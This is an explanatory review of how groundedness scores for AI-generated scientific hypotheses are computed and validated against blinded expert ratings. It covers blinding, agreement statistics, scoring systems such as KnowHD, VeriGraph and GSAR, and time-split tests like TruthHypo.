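# Groundedness scores for AI-generated scientific hypotheses compared with blinded expert review

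## What a groundedness score measures, and what blinded experts add

A groundedness score measures how well a specified body of evidence supports a piece of generated text. The evidence may be a set of retrieved papers, the output of a data analysis, or a knowledge graph (a database of entities, such as genes and diseases, joined by labelled relations). Developers attach such scores to scientific hypotheses because large language models (LLMs) now write hypotheses faster than specialists can read them. Checking has lagged behind. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 working research systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found that 83 per cent had released their code, but only 38 per cent reported any method of verifying that a result was new. To find out whether a score is meaningful, researchers ask experts to rate the same hypotheses, ideally without knowing the score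 or where the hypotheses came from, and compare the experts' ratings with the scores.

In an invented example, a model proposes that a gout drug slows kidney scarring by blocking an enzyme, E, in the cells that make scar tissue. It cites three papers. One found more E in biopsies of scarred kidneys, one showed that the drug blocks E in cultured liver cells, and one reported that mice bred without E develop less scar tissue in the lung. An automated checker compares the text with the papers and gives it a groundedness score of 0.92 out of 1. A kidney specialist, who reads the hypothesis and the papers but does not see the score, rates its support 2 out of 5. She notes that the model described all three papers correctly, but that nobody has tried the drug in kidney cells, that the biopsies cannot show whether E causes scarring or results from it, and that "slows" should be "might slow".

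The checker and the specialist could both be right, because the checker compared the citations with their sources and the specialist assessed whether the conclusion followed from the citations.

### Five properties that are easy to run together

Groundedness, in its strict sense, is whether a given source supports a statement. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple test for it. A statement s passes if a generic reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source passage. For example, "According to the biopsy study, scarred kidneys contain more E" passes, but "According to these three papers, the drug slows kidney scarring" does not. The test doesn't assess the quality of the source, so a statement drawn accurately from a sloppy study still passes.

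Faithfulness is agreement between the text and the material in the model's input, whether or not that material is good evidence. If the user's prompt wrongly stated that the drug builds up in the kidney, a hypothesis that repeated this would be faithful to its input but not grounded in any paper. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use the word in a second sense in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation faithful only if the model drew on the cited document, rather than answering from memory and then finding a document that agrees. In their experiment, up to 57 per cent of citations failed this condition. A checker given only the finished text cannot detect these failures, because the sentence and its citation look the same either way.

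Groundedness is also different from truth. The gout drug may work even though the three papers fall far short of showing that it does, and a well-supported hypothesis may fail in its first trial. Plausibility is how reasonable the idea seems to someone with background knowledge, and it doesn't require citations. Novelty is whether anyone has proposed or shown the idea before.

Ranking hypotheses by a total quality score instead of a groundedness score can favour those with weaker grounding. In *HypoKG* (Okonkwo, Okunoye and Arpinar, 2026), six LLMs wrote 13,200 hypotheses linking enzymes to rare diseases, and LLM judges (language models prompted to rate text) scored them against five written criteria. Hypotheses from prompts that named only the enzyme and the disease had the highest total, 16.68 out of 25. Those from prompts that also supplied the chain of biochemical steps between the two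 scored 15.14 and 14.96. However, hypotheses from prompts with the full chain scored higher on the one criterion that concerned use of the evidence.

Some evaluators therefore rate plausibility and faithfulness separately, as reviewers do on 1-to-5 scales in *A Scientific Claim Stability Framework for Evaluating MRI Morphometry Pipelines* (2026). Expert agreement with a score for one property also does not validate scores for other properties. In *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point to a benchmark for machine-written literature surveys whose expert study supports its scores for structure and content but does not validate its citation scores.

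### Why a hypothesis is a hard case

A summary can legitimately get a perfect groundedness score because every sentence in it should follow from the source. A hypothesis cannot, because the strict form of support is entailment, which means that if the source is true, the claim must be too. If the three papers entailed that the gout drug slows kidney scarring, the drug's effect would already be known and there would be nothing left to hypothesise. A system that selected for full support would therefore select claims that are already known. Real test sets are far from that extreme. In *HypoKG*, 94.5 per cent of the enzyme–disease pairs were classed as having no established joint coverage in PubMed, the index of biomedical papers.

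A reviewer can check only the premises, the reasoning and the strength of the wording. The premises are factual statements, and each should match its source. The reasoning connects them to the conclusion, and in the gout case it moves from liver to kidney, from lung to kidney, and from correlation to cause. The wording should be no stronger than the evidence available to whoever made the claim, a criterion Okonkwo and colleagues call evidence proportionality. They drew it from sessions with eight biochemists and metabolic disease specialists, and it was the hardest of their five criteria to score consistently. Their two LLM judges agreed least on it and most on whether an experiment could test the hypothesis.

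Wording is also easy to game, because adding "might" to almost any claim makes it proportionate to almost any evidence. *SciNets* (2026), a system that builds hypotheses from a graph of the literature, prompts its model to use uncertain terms such as "candidate mechanism". A hedge produced on instruction is weak evidence that the wording reflects the strength of the support. The same model also scores its own hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and testability as it writes them. The paper warns that these internal scores are no substitute for expert assessment.

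### What blinding removes

Blinded review withholds chosen information from the rater, and it matters which information.

Hiding the author's name prevents reputation from influencing reviewers. *Peer reviewers' willingness to review, their recommendations and quality of reviews* describes an experiment by Huber and colleagues, who invited more than 3,300 researchers to review one manuscript. When it carried a prominent author's name, 23 per cent of reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 48 per cent when it carried no name and 65 per cent when it carried a little-known author's name. *The present and future of peer review* describes the same bias towards famous authors and top institutions at a computing conference. Automated raters need blinding too, because in *When AI reviews science* (2026), telling AI referees that a paper came from a prestigious source raised their scores by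 0.25 points on average.

For generated hypotheses, the authorship question is often whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Evidence on whether that label affects ratings is mixed, and the best of it comes from literature, not science. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025) varied the labels on literary passages and found a bias towards the "human" label of 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among AI judges. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) tested short fiction with 254 participants and found no systematic effect of the label on average ratings. A label effect on expert ratings of hypotheses seems likely enough to guard against, but neither study measured its size.

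Hiding the generating condition (which system or prompt produced the text) guards against bias from reviewers who hope the new method will win. The best measurements of this bias come from medicine. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled comparisons of blinded and unblinded assessors within the same clinical trials and found that unblinded assessors probably overstate a treatment's benefit. The effect was modest, with a ratio of odds ratios of 0.86, where 1 would mean no difference.

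This form of blinding makes evidence proportionality harder to rate, though, because a rater cannot judge whether a claim goes beyond the writer's evidence without knowing what that evidence was. Okonkwo and colleagues told their LLM judges the generating condition for this reason, but withheld the condition labels from their three human experts. This better protected the humans from bias, but it meant that the two kinds of rater worked from different information.

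Hiding the automated score from experts prevents anchoring, the tendency to settle near the first answer one sees. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked crowdworkers to label excerpts from small-group community conversations, and showed some of them GPT-4's suggested labels. They then graded GPT-4 against the workers' majority labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the right labels and penalises wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against workers who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against workers who had. The score was higher because the suggestions had moved the workers' labels towards GPT-4's, not because the model had improved. Specialists may resist anchoring better than crowdworkers, but showing them the score first makes it impossible to tell whether they did. *DyMT-ESB* (2026), on social bias in chatbots, had its annotators label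 independently before a second round in which they saw the automated judge's label and reasons. According to the paper, agreement in that second round should not count as independent.

Finally, a study can keep reviewers from seeing one another's ratings, which stops them from conforming. Otherwise, agreement between two experts may reflect only one expert's judgment. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), the second expert annotator worked without seeing the first annotator's labels or the LLM judge's.

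Blinding can also be incomplete, since style gives clues to whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In a 2024 comparison of human and AI research ideas, described by Zhang and colleagues, Si and colleagues put all the proposals into a common style before review. How easily reviewers can detect the origin seems to depend on the text. In *Confidence without consensus?* (2026), Hack, Resnik and colleagues gave eight urologists 60 abstracts. The urologists recognised the AI-written ones 49.3 per cent of the time, and their confident answers were no more accurate than their hesitant ones. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found that the origin of research proposals was still partly detectable.

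### Experts as a reference point

Blinding removes some biases from expert judgement but does not make it correct. Experts share the blind spots of their field, get tired, and disagree with each other. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored the same 50 proposals, and their scores correlated at only 0.56. An expert's view on whether a new hypothesis is true is a forecast that only an experiment can confirm or refute.

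Experts have a stronger claim to authority on whether the evidence supports a hypothesis than on whether the hypothesis is true. The test that Rashkin and colleagues propose already relies on what a reader would affirm, and when the evidence is three papers on enzymes and scar tissue, that reader must be able to understand them. So a disagreement between the score and an expert is good evidence that the score is wrong about support, but much weaker evidence that the hypothesis is false.

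### Measuring agreement

Suppose a checker and a panel of blinded experts each pass or reject the same 100 claims.

| | Experts pass | Experts reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker passes | 82 | 13 | 95 |
| Checker rejects | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Percentage agreement is the share of claims on which the two verdicts match, here 82 plus 2, or 84 per cent. A checker that passed every claim without reading it would agree with the experts 85 per cent of the time.

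Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It asks how much agreement two raters would reach by luck if each kept their own pass rate but handed out verdicts at random. Here both would pass a claim with probability 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.8075 and both would reject it with probability 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075, so the expected agreement is 0.815. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond luck, divided by the most that could have been achieved beyond luck:

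κ = (0.84 − 0.815) / (1 − 0.815) ≈ 0.14

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so this checker does barely better than chance. Its kappa is low because it caught only 2 of the 15 claims that the experts rejected (right-hand column). *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports similar figures from a real test of 14 LLMs as judges of feedback on students' Python programs. The judges typically accepted over 96 per cent of the valid feedback but rejected under 25 per cent of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5 per cent of the feedback was invalid.

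The gap between raw agreement and kappa is often large. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 LLM judges with human preferences on one widely used benchmark and found gaps of 34 to 41 percentage points, although some of the gap may arise because their raw figure excludes items that humans called a tie. They also found two judges that gave nearly the same verdicts on every rerun but favoured answers because of their position on the page, so stable results across reruns don't show that a checker is right.

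Kappa becomes erratic when nearly every item gets the same rating, because the agreement expected by chance climbs towards the observed agreement. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a kappa of −0.11 for raters who agreed exactly on 78.6 per cent of items. For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) uses two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which estimate chance agreement differently. On the table above they come to 0.68 and 0.80, but the checker that passes everything would score higher, at 0.70 and 0.83. No single coefficient is reliable when rejections are rare, and the full table is more informative than any of them.

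Rank correlation suits scores on a scale because it compares the order in which two raters place the items. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It works well only if the scores vary enough. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), human raters gave high marks to every correctly matched pair of database entries, and their correlation with LLM judges on those pairs was only 0.23 to 0.41. According to the paper, so little variation in scores lowers a rank correlation by itself.

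Rank correlation also ignores calibration, which is how well a score's values match how often, or how strongly, the claims given those values are supported. If a score is calibrated, about nine in ten of the claims it rates 0.9 should be supported. LLM confidence is often poorly calibrated. *HyGRAIL* (2026), a hypothesis-screening system, sets its cut-off on separate validation data because such numbers can be miscalibrated or bunch in a narrow range. A score can even rank claims perfectly and still be too high throughout. Suppose experts rate the support for three hypotheses at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and a checker returns 0.7, 0.85 and 0.95. A laboratory choosing one hypothesis to test would still pick the best-supported one, because the order is correct, but a laboratory that funds everything above 0.6 would pay for three projects instead of one.

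In the 100-claim table, the checker rates 95 per cent of claims as supported, 10 points more than the experts' 85 per cent. This gap is 13 wrong passes minus 3 wrong rejections, and it depends on the batch of claims as much as on the checker. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates quality when few items are good and understates it when most are. For example, a judge that wrongly accepts 30 per cent of bad items and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good ones overstates quality when less than 75 per cent of the items are good, and understates it when more than 75 per cent are. For the checker in the table, with the experts' verdicts as the reference, that threshold is about 96 per cent.

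## How the scores are computed

To compute most groundedness scores for hypotheses, a program splits the text into atomic claims (short statements that it can check one at a time), gathers evidence on each, and reports the fraction that the evidence supports. KnowHD, a checker for biomedical hypotheses, works this way. *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives KnowHD's prompts and settings for every step.

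### Claim-by-claim scoring in KnowHD

KnowHD was built to check hypotheses that propose a relation between two named things, such as a chemical and a gene. An LLM reasons step by step before stating each hypothesis, and KnowHD checks both the reasoning and the conclusion.

The scoring method first prompts an LLM to summarise the whole text as a list of claims. The prompt doesn't specify how small a claim should be or how to handle words such as "might", so both are left to the LLM.

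For each claim, KnowHD then gathers evidence from papers, a knowledge graph, or both. To find papers, it searches PubMed passages with BM25, a formula that ranks a passage higher the more often it contains the claim's words. The formula gives rare words more weight and adjusts for the passage's length. KnowHD keeps the top eight passages. Xiong and colleagues chose keyword matching over methods that compare meanings because the latter often work poorly with gene names.

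For the graph, an LLM lists the entities in the claim, and KnowHD matches each one to its entry in PubTator 3.0, a graph of relations extracted from biomedical papers. KnowHD then collects every edge between two entities in the claim. For "the drug blocks E", it would collect any edge between the drug and E.

Finally, an LLM reads the claim alongside the evidence and outputs 1 if the evidence supports the claim and 0 if it does not. The groundedness of a hypothesis h is the average of these verdicts:

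groundedness(h) = (1 / |C(h)|) × Σ 1[context(p) ⊨ p], summed over every claim p in C(h)

Here C(h) is the set of atomic claims from the hypothesis and its reasoning, |C(h)| is the number of claims, and context(p) is the evidence gathered for claim p. The symbol ⊨ means "entails", and 1[…] equals 1 if the entailment holds and 0 otherwise.

The formula requires the materials to entail the claim, but under the prompt the LLM only has to judge whether they "support" it. In the gout-drug example, the three papers on enzyme E arguably support the idea that the drug slows kidney scarring, but they don't entail it. A lenient LLM could therefore pass the one claim that the kidney specialist would reject, and readers couldn't tell from the final score which standard the LLM had applied.

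### How padding raises the score

Suppose that KnowHD splits the gout-drug hypothesis into five claims and that its LLM applies the strict standard.

| Atomic claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scarred kidneys contain more E | Biopsy study | 1 |
| The drug blocks E in cultured liver cells | Cell study | 1 |
| Mice bred without E develop less scar tissue in the lung | Mouse study | 1 |
| Doctors prescribe the drug for gout | Many papers | 1 |
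| The drug slows kidney scarring by blocking E | None | 0 |

Four of the five claims pass, so the score is 0.8. If the model had also written five true background sentences, such as "kidneys filter the blood" and "uric acid crystals cause gout", nine of ten claims would pass. The score would rise to 0.9, although the new causal link would have no more support than before. Three more background sentences would bring the score to 12/13, or 0.92, the same as in the original example. With n supported claims and one unsupported claim, the score is n / (n + 1), so a writer can bring it as close to 1 as they like by adding background, without finding any evidence for the hypothesis.

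The formula gives every claim the same weight, whether it is a textbook fact or the proposal's main claim, so a model that explains more background will score higher than a terse one with the same idea, even if the writer isn't trying to game the score. A system that uses the score to choose among candidate hypotheses, like that of Xiong and colleagues, will tend to choose the wordier one if all else is equal.

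When Xiong and colleagues looked for errors among high-scoring hypotheses, they found that some merely repeated or paraphrased the prompt, without any real reasoning. Others wrongly concluded that two entities were unrelated, despite evidence that they were related.

The design of their test also limits the graph evidence. They asked for hypotheses about pairs of entities with no edge between them in the part of the graph built from papers published before 2023. KnowHD collects an edge only if both ends appear in the claim. If KnowHD searches that same part of the graph, it will find no edges for a claim that names only the pair, and a score based on the graph alone will depend entirely on the other claims.

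Reporting the verdict on the central claim separately would solve much of the padding problem, but KnowHD doesn't mark which claim in its list is central.

### How missed evidence lowers the score

The opposite error occurs when the checker misses support that exists in the literature. Suppose the paper on liver cells calls them "hepatocytes" and uses an older name for E. BM25 matches words, so eight less relevant passages could outrank the paper. The LLM correctly finds no support for the claim in those eight, and the score drops from 0.8 to 0.6.

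Suppose also that the mouse study was mainly about asthma and reported lung scarring only in a table near the end. A checker that searched only abstracts would fail that claim too, and the score would be 0.4, even though the evidence for the hypothesis is the same as when the score was 0.8. KnowHD is probably vulnerable to this error, because PubMed mostly holds abstracts and links to full papers elsewhere.

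KnowHD can miss support that takes two steps in the graph, because it only collects edges with both ends in the claim. If one edge joins the drug to E and another joins E to scarring, KnowHD collects neither for the claim "the drug reduces scarring", which doesn't mention E.

A hypothesis's groundedness score depends partly on which sources KnowHD uses. Xiong and colleagues report scores for one set of hypotheses about chemicals and genes that GPT-4o-mini wrote without any supplied material. Average groundedness was 44.8 per cent when KnowHD used the graph alone, 67.3 per cent with the literature alone and 74.5 per cent with both. Adding the graph to the literature closed more than a fifth of the gap to 100 per cent. Unless the LLM was wrong about the added edges, a good part of that gap was therefore due to the search rather than the hypotheses.

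The score also depends on whether the model and the checker used the same source. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its chemical and gene hypotheses using the literature, 76.3 per cent of the claims passed a check against the literature, compared with 51.1 per cent when it used the graph. Some of this gap may reflect a real difference in groundedness, but a checker that runs the same kind of search as the model is bound to find much of the same material. Two systems' scores are therefore hard to compare unless the checker is equally likely to find the evidence that each one used.

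Padding raises the score above the level of support that blinded experts would report, and missed evidence lowers it below that level. These errors can cancel out, so a score may match the experts' rating by accident.

### VeriGraph: evidence from the system's own record

*VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same basic fraction to AI agents that analyse data, but takes the evidence from each agent's own working. The agent writes and runs Python code and records how each statement depends on the data. In one example, a warehouse holds 120 units, uses 30 a day and must wait six days for a delivery. The agent computes that stock will run out in four days, attaches a sentence to that number, and combines it with similar sentences to recommend restocking this warehouse before two others. The record is a graph that leads from the raw table to the recommendation.

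To compute what Jin and colleagues call the grounding rate, an LLM splits each final answer into atomic claims. For each claim, a program picks the entries in the record that best match its numbers, words and phrases. An LLM then decides whether those entries are sufficient, with instructions to be conservative and to count weak evidence as no support. The result is pooled over all the answers:

grounding rate = supported claims in all answers / total claims in all answers

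Pooling claims across answers gives long answers more influence. If one answer has 20 claims, all supported, and another has five claims, none supported, the grounding rate is 20 out of 25, or 0.8. Under KnowHD's formula, the two answers would score 1 and 0, for an average of 0.5.

The grounding rate is closer to a measure of faithfulness than of support from outside sources, because the evidence is the agent's own record. The software rejects a sentence that has no link to a computed value, but it doesn't check that the sentence describes the value correctly. If the agent computed a mean and called it a median, that sentence could count as evidence for a final answer about the median.

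Grounding rates are also not fully comparable between systems, because the form of the evidence differs. VeriGraph's rate was 87.6 per cent, and the best of the other agents, GPT-5.4 with a Python tool, reached 78.5 per cent. VeriGraph's evidence was a compact set of claims, while GPT-5.4's was a full transcript of its reasoning, code and output. The gap may partly reflect how easy it is to find support in each kind of record.

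The prompt that splits the answers into claims is a bigger problem for using the method on hypotheses. It instructs the LLM to remove "purely rhetorical or hedging text" and to keep the original meaning, but an LLM that follows the first instruction could easily turn "the drug might slow kidney scarring" into "the drug slows kidney scarring". The cautious and overconfident versions would then get the same score, so the score could not measure evidence proportionality.

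The grounding rate also does not account for what an answer leaves out. Jin and colleagues trained one version of their agent on single steps but not on complete analyses. That version had a grounding rate of 95.0 per cent, higher than the finished system's, but scored only 6.2 on TableBench, a set of questions about tables. The finished system scored 73.6. They report grounding alongside task performance for this reason. In the gout example, deleting the hypothesis and keeping the four background claims would raise the score from 0.8 to 1.

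VeriGraph also checks reasoning, but Jin and colleagues use this check to train the agent, not to compute the grounding rate. Whenever the agent derives one claim from others, an LLM judges whether the conclusion follows. Jin and colleagues prompt it to reject any causal interpretation that goes beyond the premises. This check would catch the unsupported inference from liver cells to kidneys, which a claim-by-claim average hides among the background facts. It would also reject almost every real hypothesis, so it is more useful for showing which steps go beyond the evidence than for deciding which hypotheses to keep.

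### GSAR: weights for different kinds of evidence

Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, replaces the equal weights with weights that depend on the type of evidence. GSAR is designed for groups of AI agents that investigate faults in computer systems. An LLM judge sorts the claims in a report into four classes: grounded, ungrounded, contradicted and complementary. A complementary claim offers an alternative view that neither repeats nor conflicts with the others. Each claim also gets a weight, for example 1.0 if it rests on a direct match with a tool's output and 0.6 if it is an inference. The score is:

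S = (W(G) + W(K)) / (W(G) + W(U) + ρ × W(X) + W(K))

W is the total weight of the claims in a class, and G, U, X and K are the grounded, ungrounded, contradicted and complementary classes. The number ρ, which Kamelhar calls the contradiction penalty, is between 0 and 1 and defaults to 0.5.

Kamelhar works through the score for a report on an overloaded server. Two grounded claims have a total weight of 1.95, and one complementary claim has a weight of 0.85. One ungrounded inference and one contradicted inference have a weight of 0.6 each. The score is 2.80 / 3.70, or about 0.76. By default, GSAR releases a report that scores at least 0.80, rewrites one that scores from 0.65 up to 0.80, and investigates again if the score is lower, so it would rewrite this one.

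For grounded claims, the weights work as intended, and a report that rests on inferences usually scores lower than one that rests on direct observations. But a low weight on an ungrounded claim raises the score, because the claim adds less to the denominator. In the gout example, if the four background claims have a weight of 1 and the new link counts as an inference with a weight of 0.6, the score is 4 / 4.6, or 0.87, compared with 0.80 under equal weights. Kamelhar's own example scores 0.76 but would score 0.67 under equal weights.

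The same thing seems to happen in Kamelhar's experiments. In one, an LLM summarised evidence about 200 factual claims, with instructions to include at least one confident statement in each summary that the evidence did not support. Switching to equal weights lowered the average score by 0.04 to 0.08, depending on the judge. Kamelhar counts this in favour of typed weights, but since every summary was supposed to contain an unsupported statement, the lower score may well have been more accurate.

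The contradiction penalty has a similar quirk. At the default setting, a contradicted claim adds only half its weight to the denominator, while an ungrounded claim adds all of it. If a trial found that the gout drug does not slow kidney scarring, the new link would move from ungrounded to contradicted, and this evidence against the hypothesis would raise its score from 0.87 to 4 / 4.3, or 0.93. Even at the maximum of ρ = 1, a contradicted claim lowers the score no more than an ungrounded one. The penalty lowers scores only in comparison with ignoring contradictions altogether, which would have raised the server report's score to 0.82 and released the report.

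Complementary claims count in full towards the score, so the score depends heavily on which claims the judge classes as complementary. Kamelhar ran GSAR on 200 claims from FEVER, a public dataset in which human annotators labelled claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information in Wikipedia. Claude Opus 4.7, the judge, classed 44 per cent of the claims that lacked enough information as complementary. GSAR released 100 of the 200 claims, but only 18 if complementary claims counted as ungrounded. In a later run on 1,000 claims, the same judge classed 2.6 per cent of the claims that lacked enough information as complementary, a change large enough to make the score hard to interpret as a measure of support.

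Kamelhar compared GSAR's scores with grades from a separate LLM, not with human ratings, using 50 items of each kind. The rank correlation was 0.53 for single claims. For the summaries with deliberate overreach it was −0.24, with a confidence interval from −0.49 to 0.02, so higher scores did not go with better grades. This was partly because the judge often treated statements such as "the passages do not mention X" as grounded. These true statements acted as padding, raising the scores of summaries that also contained fabrications.

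### Overlap scores

An overlap score measures how many of the names in a text also appear in its input. IAN, a system from the US National Eye Institute, uses one to check reports on gene activity. Nagarajan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *IAN*, describe how it takes a list of genes whose activity differs between patients and healthy people, runs standard analyses to find the biological pathways they belong to, and has an LLM interpret the results. The score is:

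G = |GT ∩ LLM| / |LLM|

GT is the set of genes and pathway terms in the input and the standard results, and LLM is the set of genes and terms in the model's report. If a report names 50 genes and 49 of them are in the input, G is 0.98. The calculation needs little compute and no judgement from a model, gives the same answer every time, and reliably catches invented gene names.

IAN scored 100 per cent on 7,942 names and identifiers from two datasets, one on uveitis (an inflammation of the eye) and one on Behçet's disease. For uveitis, it proposed that abnormal activity of three genes, RELB, SMAD4 and ATF3, changes the activity of others, amplifying inflammation. Nagarajan and colleagues cite studies linking RELB to inflammation in general, but write that no known study reports a direct role for it in uveitis. This did not lower the score, which covers only the names and not the links between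 them, so it would still have been 100 per cent if the report had claimed that RELB protects against uveitis.

Nagarajan and colleagues also asked eight experts to rate IAN's reports, which averaged 4.75 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.25 for trustworthiness. These ratings are encouraging about the reports, but they can't validate a groundedness score that was 100 per cent in every case.

A looser measure of overlap compares meanings instead of names. Nagarajan and colleagues used BERT, an older language model, to turn the input and the reports into lists of numbers, and found an average similarity of 0.75. This shows that the two cover similar topics, but it is weak evidence about any particular link, since "E causes scarring" and "E prevents scarring" also cover similar topics.

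### Trained alignment models

Some checkers use a smaller model trained for the single task of deciding whether one text supports another. AlignScore, which Zha and colleagues published in 2023, is a well-known example. They trained a language model on 4.7 million examples from tasks such as fact verification, question answering and paraphrase detection, all recast as the question of whether text A supports text B. To score a long text, AlignScore cuts the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words) and the generated text into sentences. It scores every sentence against every chunk, keeps each sentence's best score and averages the results:

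AlignScore = average over sentences of (highest alignment with any chunk)

Taking the best chunk makes sense because a sentence needs support from only one place in a long document, but AlignScore can then miss support that is spread across chunks. For example, "The drug blocks an enzyme that scarred kidneys contain in excess" follows from the cell study and the biopsy study together but from neither alone, so it could get a low score. KnowHD avoids this problem by giving its LLM all the passages at once. Because AlignScore averages over sentences, it is as vulnerable to padding as KnowHD.

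Vectara's HHEM-2.1-Open works similarly. It takes a source and a statement and returns a probability that the statement is faithful to the source. Kamelhar tested it on 200 FEVER claims, and it scored every claim that the evidence refuted below 0.5. RAGAS, a claim-by-claim method with GPT-5.4 as its judge, did so for 63 per cent of the refuted claims. Overall accuracy was similar, at 86 per cent for HHEM and 88 per cent for RAGAS. However, HHEM's training data included FEVER, so it was tested on familiar material, and short claims about Wikipedia articles are very different from a proposed mechanism for kidney scarring.

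A model of this kind uses only the two texts it is given. It doesn't search for others, so it can't detect that someone supplied the wrong paper or left out a contradicting one. It also returns a number without giving a reason, so an expert who disagrees can't tell whether the model misread a gene name or applied a looser standard of support.

### LLM judges with a rubric

An LLM judge can also rate a whole text against a rubric (a set of written criteria) without splitting it into claims, as the judges in *HypoKG* did. A rubric can cover the reasoning and the wording, which claim-by-claim methods handle badly. However, the judge may confuse how well the evidence supports the text with the text's other qualities, and the amount of evidence in the judge's prompt varies widely.

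Jin and colleagues train their agent with two such judges, both of which score from 0 to 3. For questions with a known answer, the judge compares the agent's claims with that answer and gives a 3 only if they are complete and free of errors. This works well for data analysis but is impossible for a new hypothesis, which has no known answer.

The other judge handles open-ended research questions, which are closer to hypotheses. It considers relevance, depth and logical soundness, and reserves a 3 for claims that go beyond the obvious. Its evidence is a summary of the agent's work with at most six messages of 280 characters each, which is shorter than many abstracts. According to the prompt, the summary is meant for checking whether the work supports the claims, but none of the four scoring levels mentions such support. An unsupported claim could therefore get full marks if it is insightful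 and plausible, while a modest, well-supported one would probably get a 2 for lacking depth.

These ratings also vary more between judges than simple verdicts do. Jin and colleagues had two LLMs assess the same 50 examples of each task. The LLMs mostly agreed on whether an answer was correct and whether an inference was valid. When they scored research reports for content and format on a five-point scale, the differences between their scores averaged close to zero but were more spread out. The average over many reports may therefore be stable even if the rating of any single report depends on the judge.

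### Scores that the generator gives its own output

The simplest method is to have the model rate its own hypothesis. *SciNets* does this on scales from 0 to 1 for novelty, feasibility and testability, none of which measures groundedness. The model can draw on its training and the results of its search through a graph of the literature, but no separate step checks the hypothesis against the papers.

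*SciNets* also reports a structural measure that allows a rough comparison. Before writing, the system finds chains of linked concepts in its graph. Afterwards, it extracts the causal chain from each finished hypothesis. The drop rate is the proportion of the chain's length that was lost on the way:

drop rate = max(0, 1 − average length of written chains / average length of graph chains)

For a question about Alzheimer's disease and information theory, the graph chains had an average length of 3.4 and the written chains had a length of 0, so the drop rate was 1.00. The paper's interpretation is that the model avoided proposing a mechanism that the literature didn't support. Yet the model gave these hypotheses an average feasibility of 0.91, the highest of the six test questions. A question about gut bacteria and brain development had a drop rate of 0.00 and the lowest feasibility, 0.78.

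Average feasibility was 0.82 for the three questions whose chains survived and 0.84 for the three whose chains disappeared. Six questions are too few to establish much, but there is no sign that the model was less confident when its reasoning had less structure. All 18 averages, covering three qualities for each of six questions, lay between 0.78 and 0.91, which leaves little room to separate strong hypotheses from weak ones.

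The drop rate is an imperfect measure of grounding because it compares the lengths of the chains, not their contents. For the question about gut bacteria, the graph chains had an average length of 3.2 and the written chains 4.33. The formula gives a drop rate of zero whenever the written chains are longer, which the paper describes as perfect grounding. The drop rate would be zero whether the extra steps came from the papers or the model made them up.

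## Tests on hypotheses whose answers are known

A groundedness score is more useful if high-scoring hypotheses turn out to be true more often than low-scoring ones. To test this without waiting years, researchers use a time-split design. They choose a cut-off date, have a model write hypotheses from papers published before that date, and compare the hypotheses with later findings. In the gout-drug example, the model would see only papers from before 2023, and researchers would check its hypothesis against a kidney trial from 2024.

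The design tests whether hypotheses are true rather than how well the evidence supported them, so it can't show whether 0.8 was the right score for the evidence at the time. The test is also easily spoiled if anything from after the cut-off reaches the model, its search tools or the checker, and a language model's training data may already include the answer.

### TruthHypo

Xiong and colleagues built a time-split test called TruthHypo to accompany their checker, KnowHD. KnowHD scores a hypothesis by the share of its claims that have support. For the test, they divided the relations in the PubTator graph into a "seen" part, from papers before 2023, and an "unseen" part, from papers from 2024 onwards. They kept an unseen relation only if more than one paper reported it and no seen relation joined the same two entities.

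TruthHypo has 2,024 pairs: 1,209 of a chemical and a gene, 268 of a disease and a gene, and 547 of two genes. For each pair, the model must choose one of two opposite effects (such as a positive or negative correlation) or "no relation". "No relation" is the right answer for 674 pairs, which Xiong and colleagues added to catch models that report a link for every pair.

The year 2023 falls between the two parts. The filter, as the paper describes it, would let through a relation that one team reported in 2023 and others repeated in 2024. The models' training data ran up to 2024, so it may have included some of the answers, which could have raised the models' accuracy. KnowHD's evidence, however, stopped before 2023.

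Xiong and colleagues tested four models in four settings. The models worked from memory alone, with chains of relations from the seen graph, with 32 passages from older PubMed papers, or with both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Memory alone | With graph | With literature | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.23 | 43.73 | 44.76 | 39.62 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.03 | 60.18 | 54.84 | 57.95 |
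| GPT-4o-mini | 58.79 | 58.65 | 56.67 | 59.93 |
| GPT-4o | 61.81 | 62.15 | 60.82 | 66.95 |

With both sources, the smallest model scored below the 41 per cent that always giving the most common answer for each type of pair would achieve. These models are all old, and current ones would probably score higher. Whether KnowHD could distinguish the models' right answers from their wrong ones is a more lasting question.

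### Higher scores went with more correct answers

Groundedness scores could identify correct hypotheses to some extent. With both sources, GPT-4o-mini got 60.96 per cent of the chemical–gene pairs right. Among its hypotheses with groundedness above 80 per cent, it got 72.77 per cent right. Xiong and colleagues found a positive relationship between groundedness and accuracy more generally.

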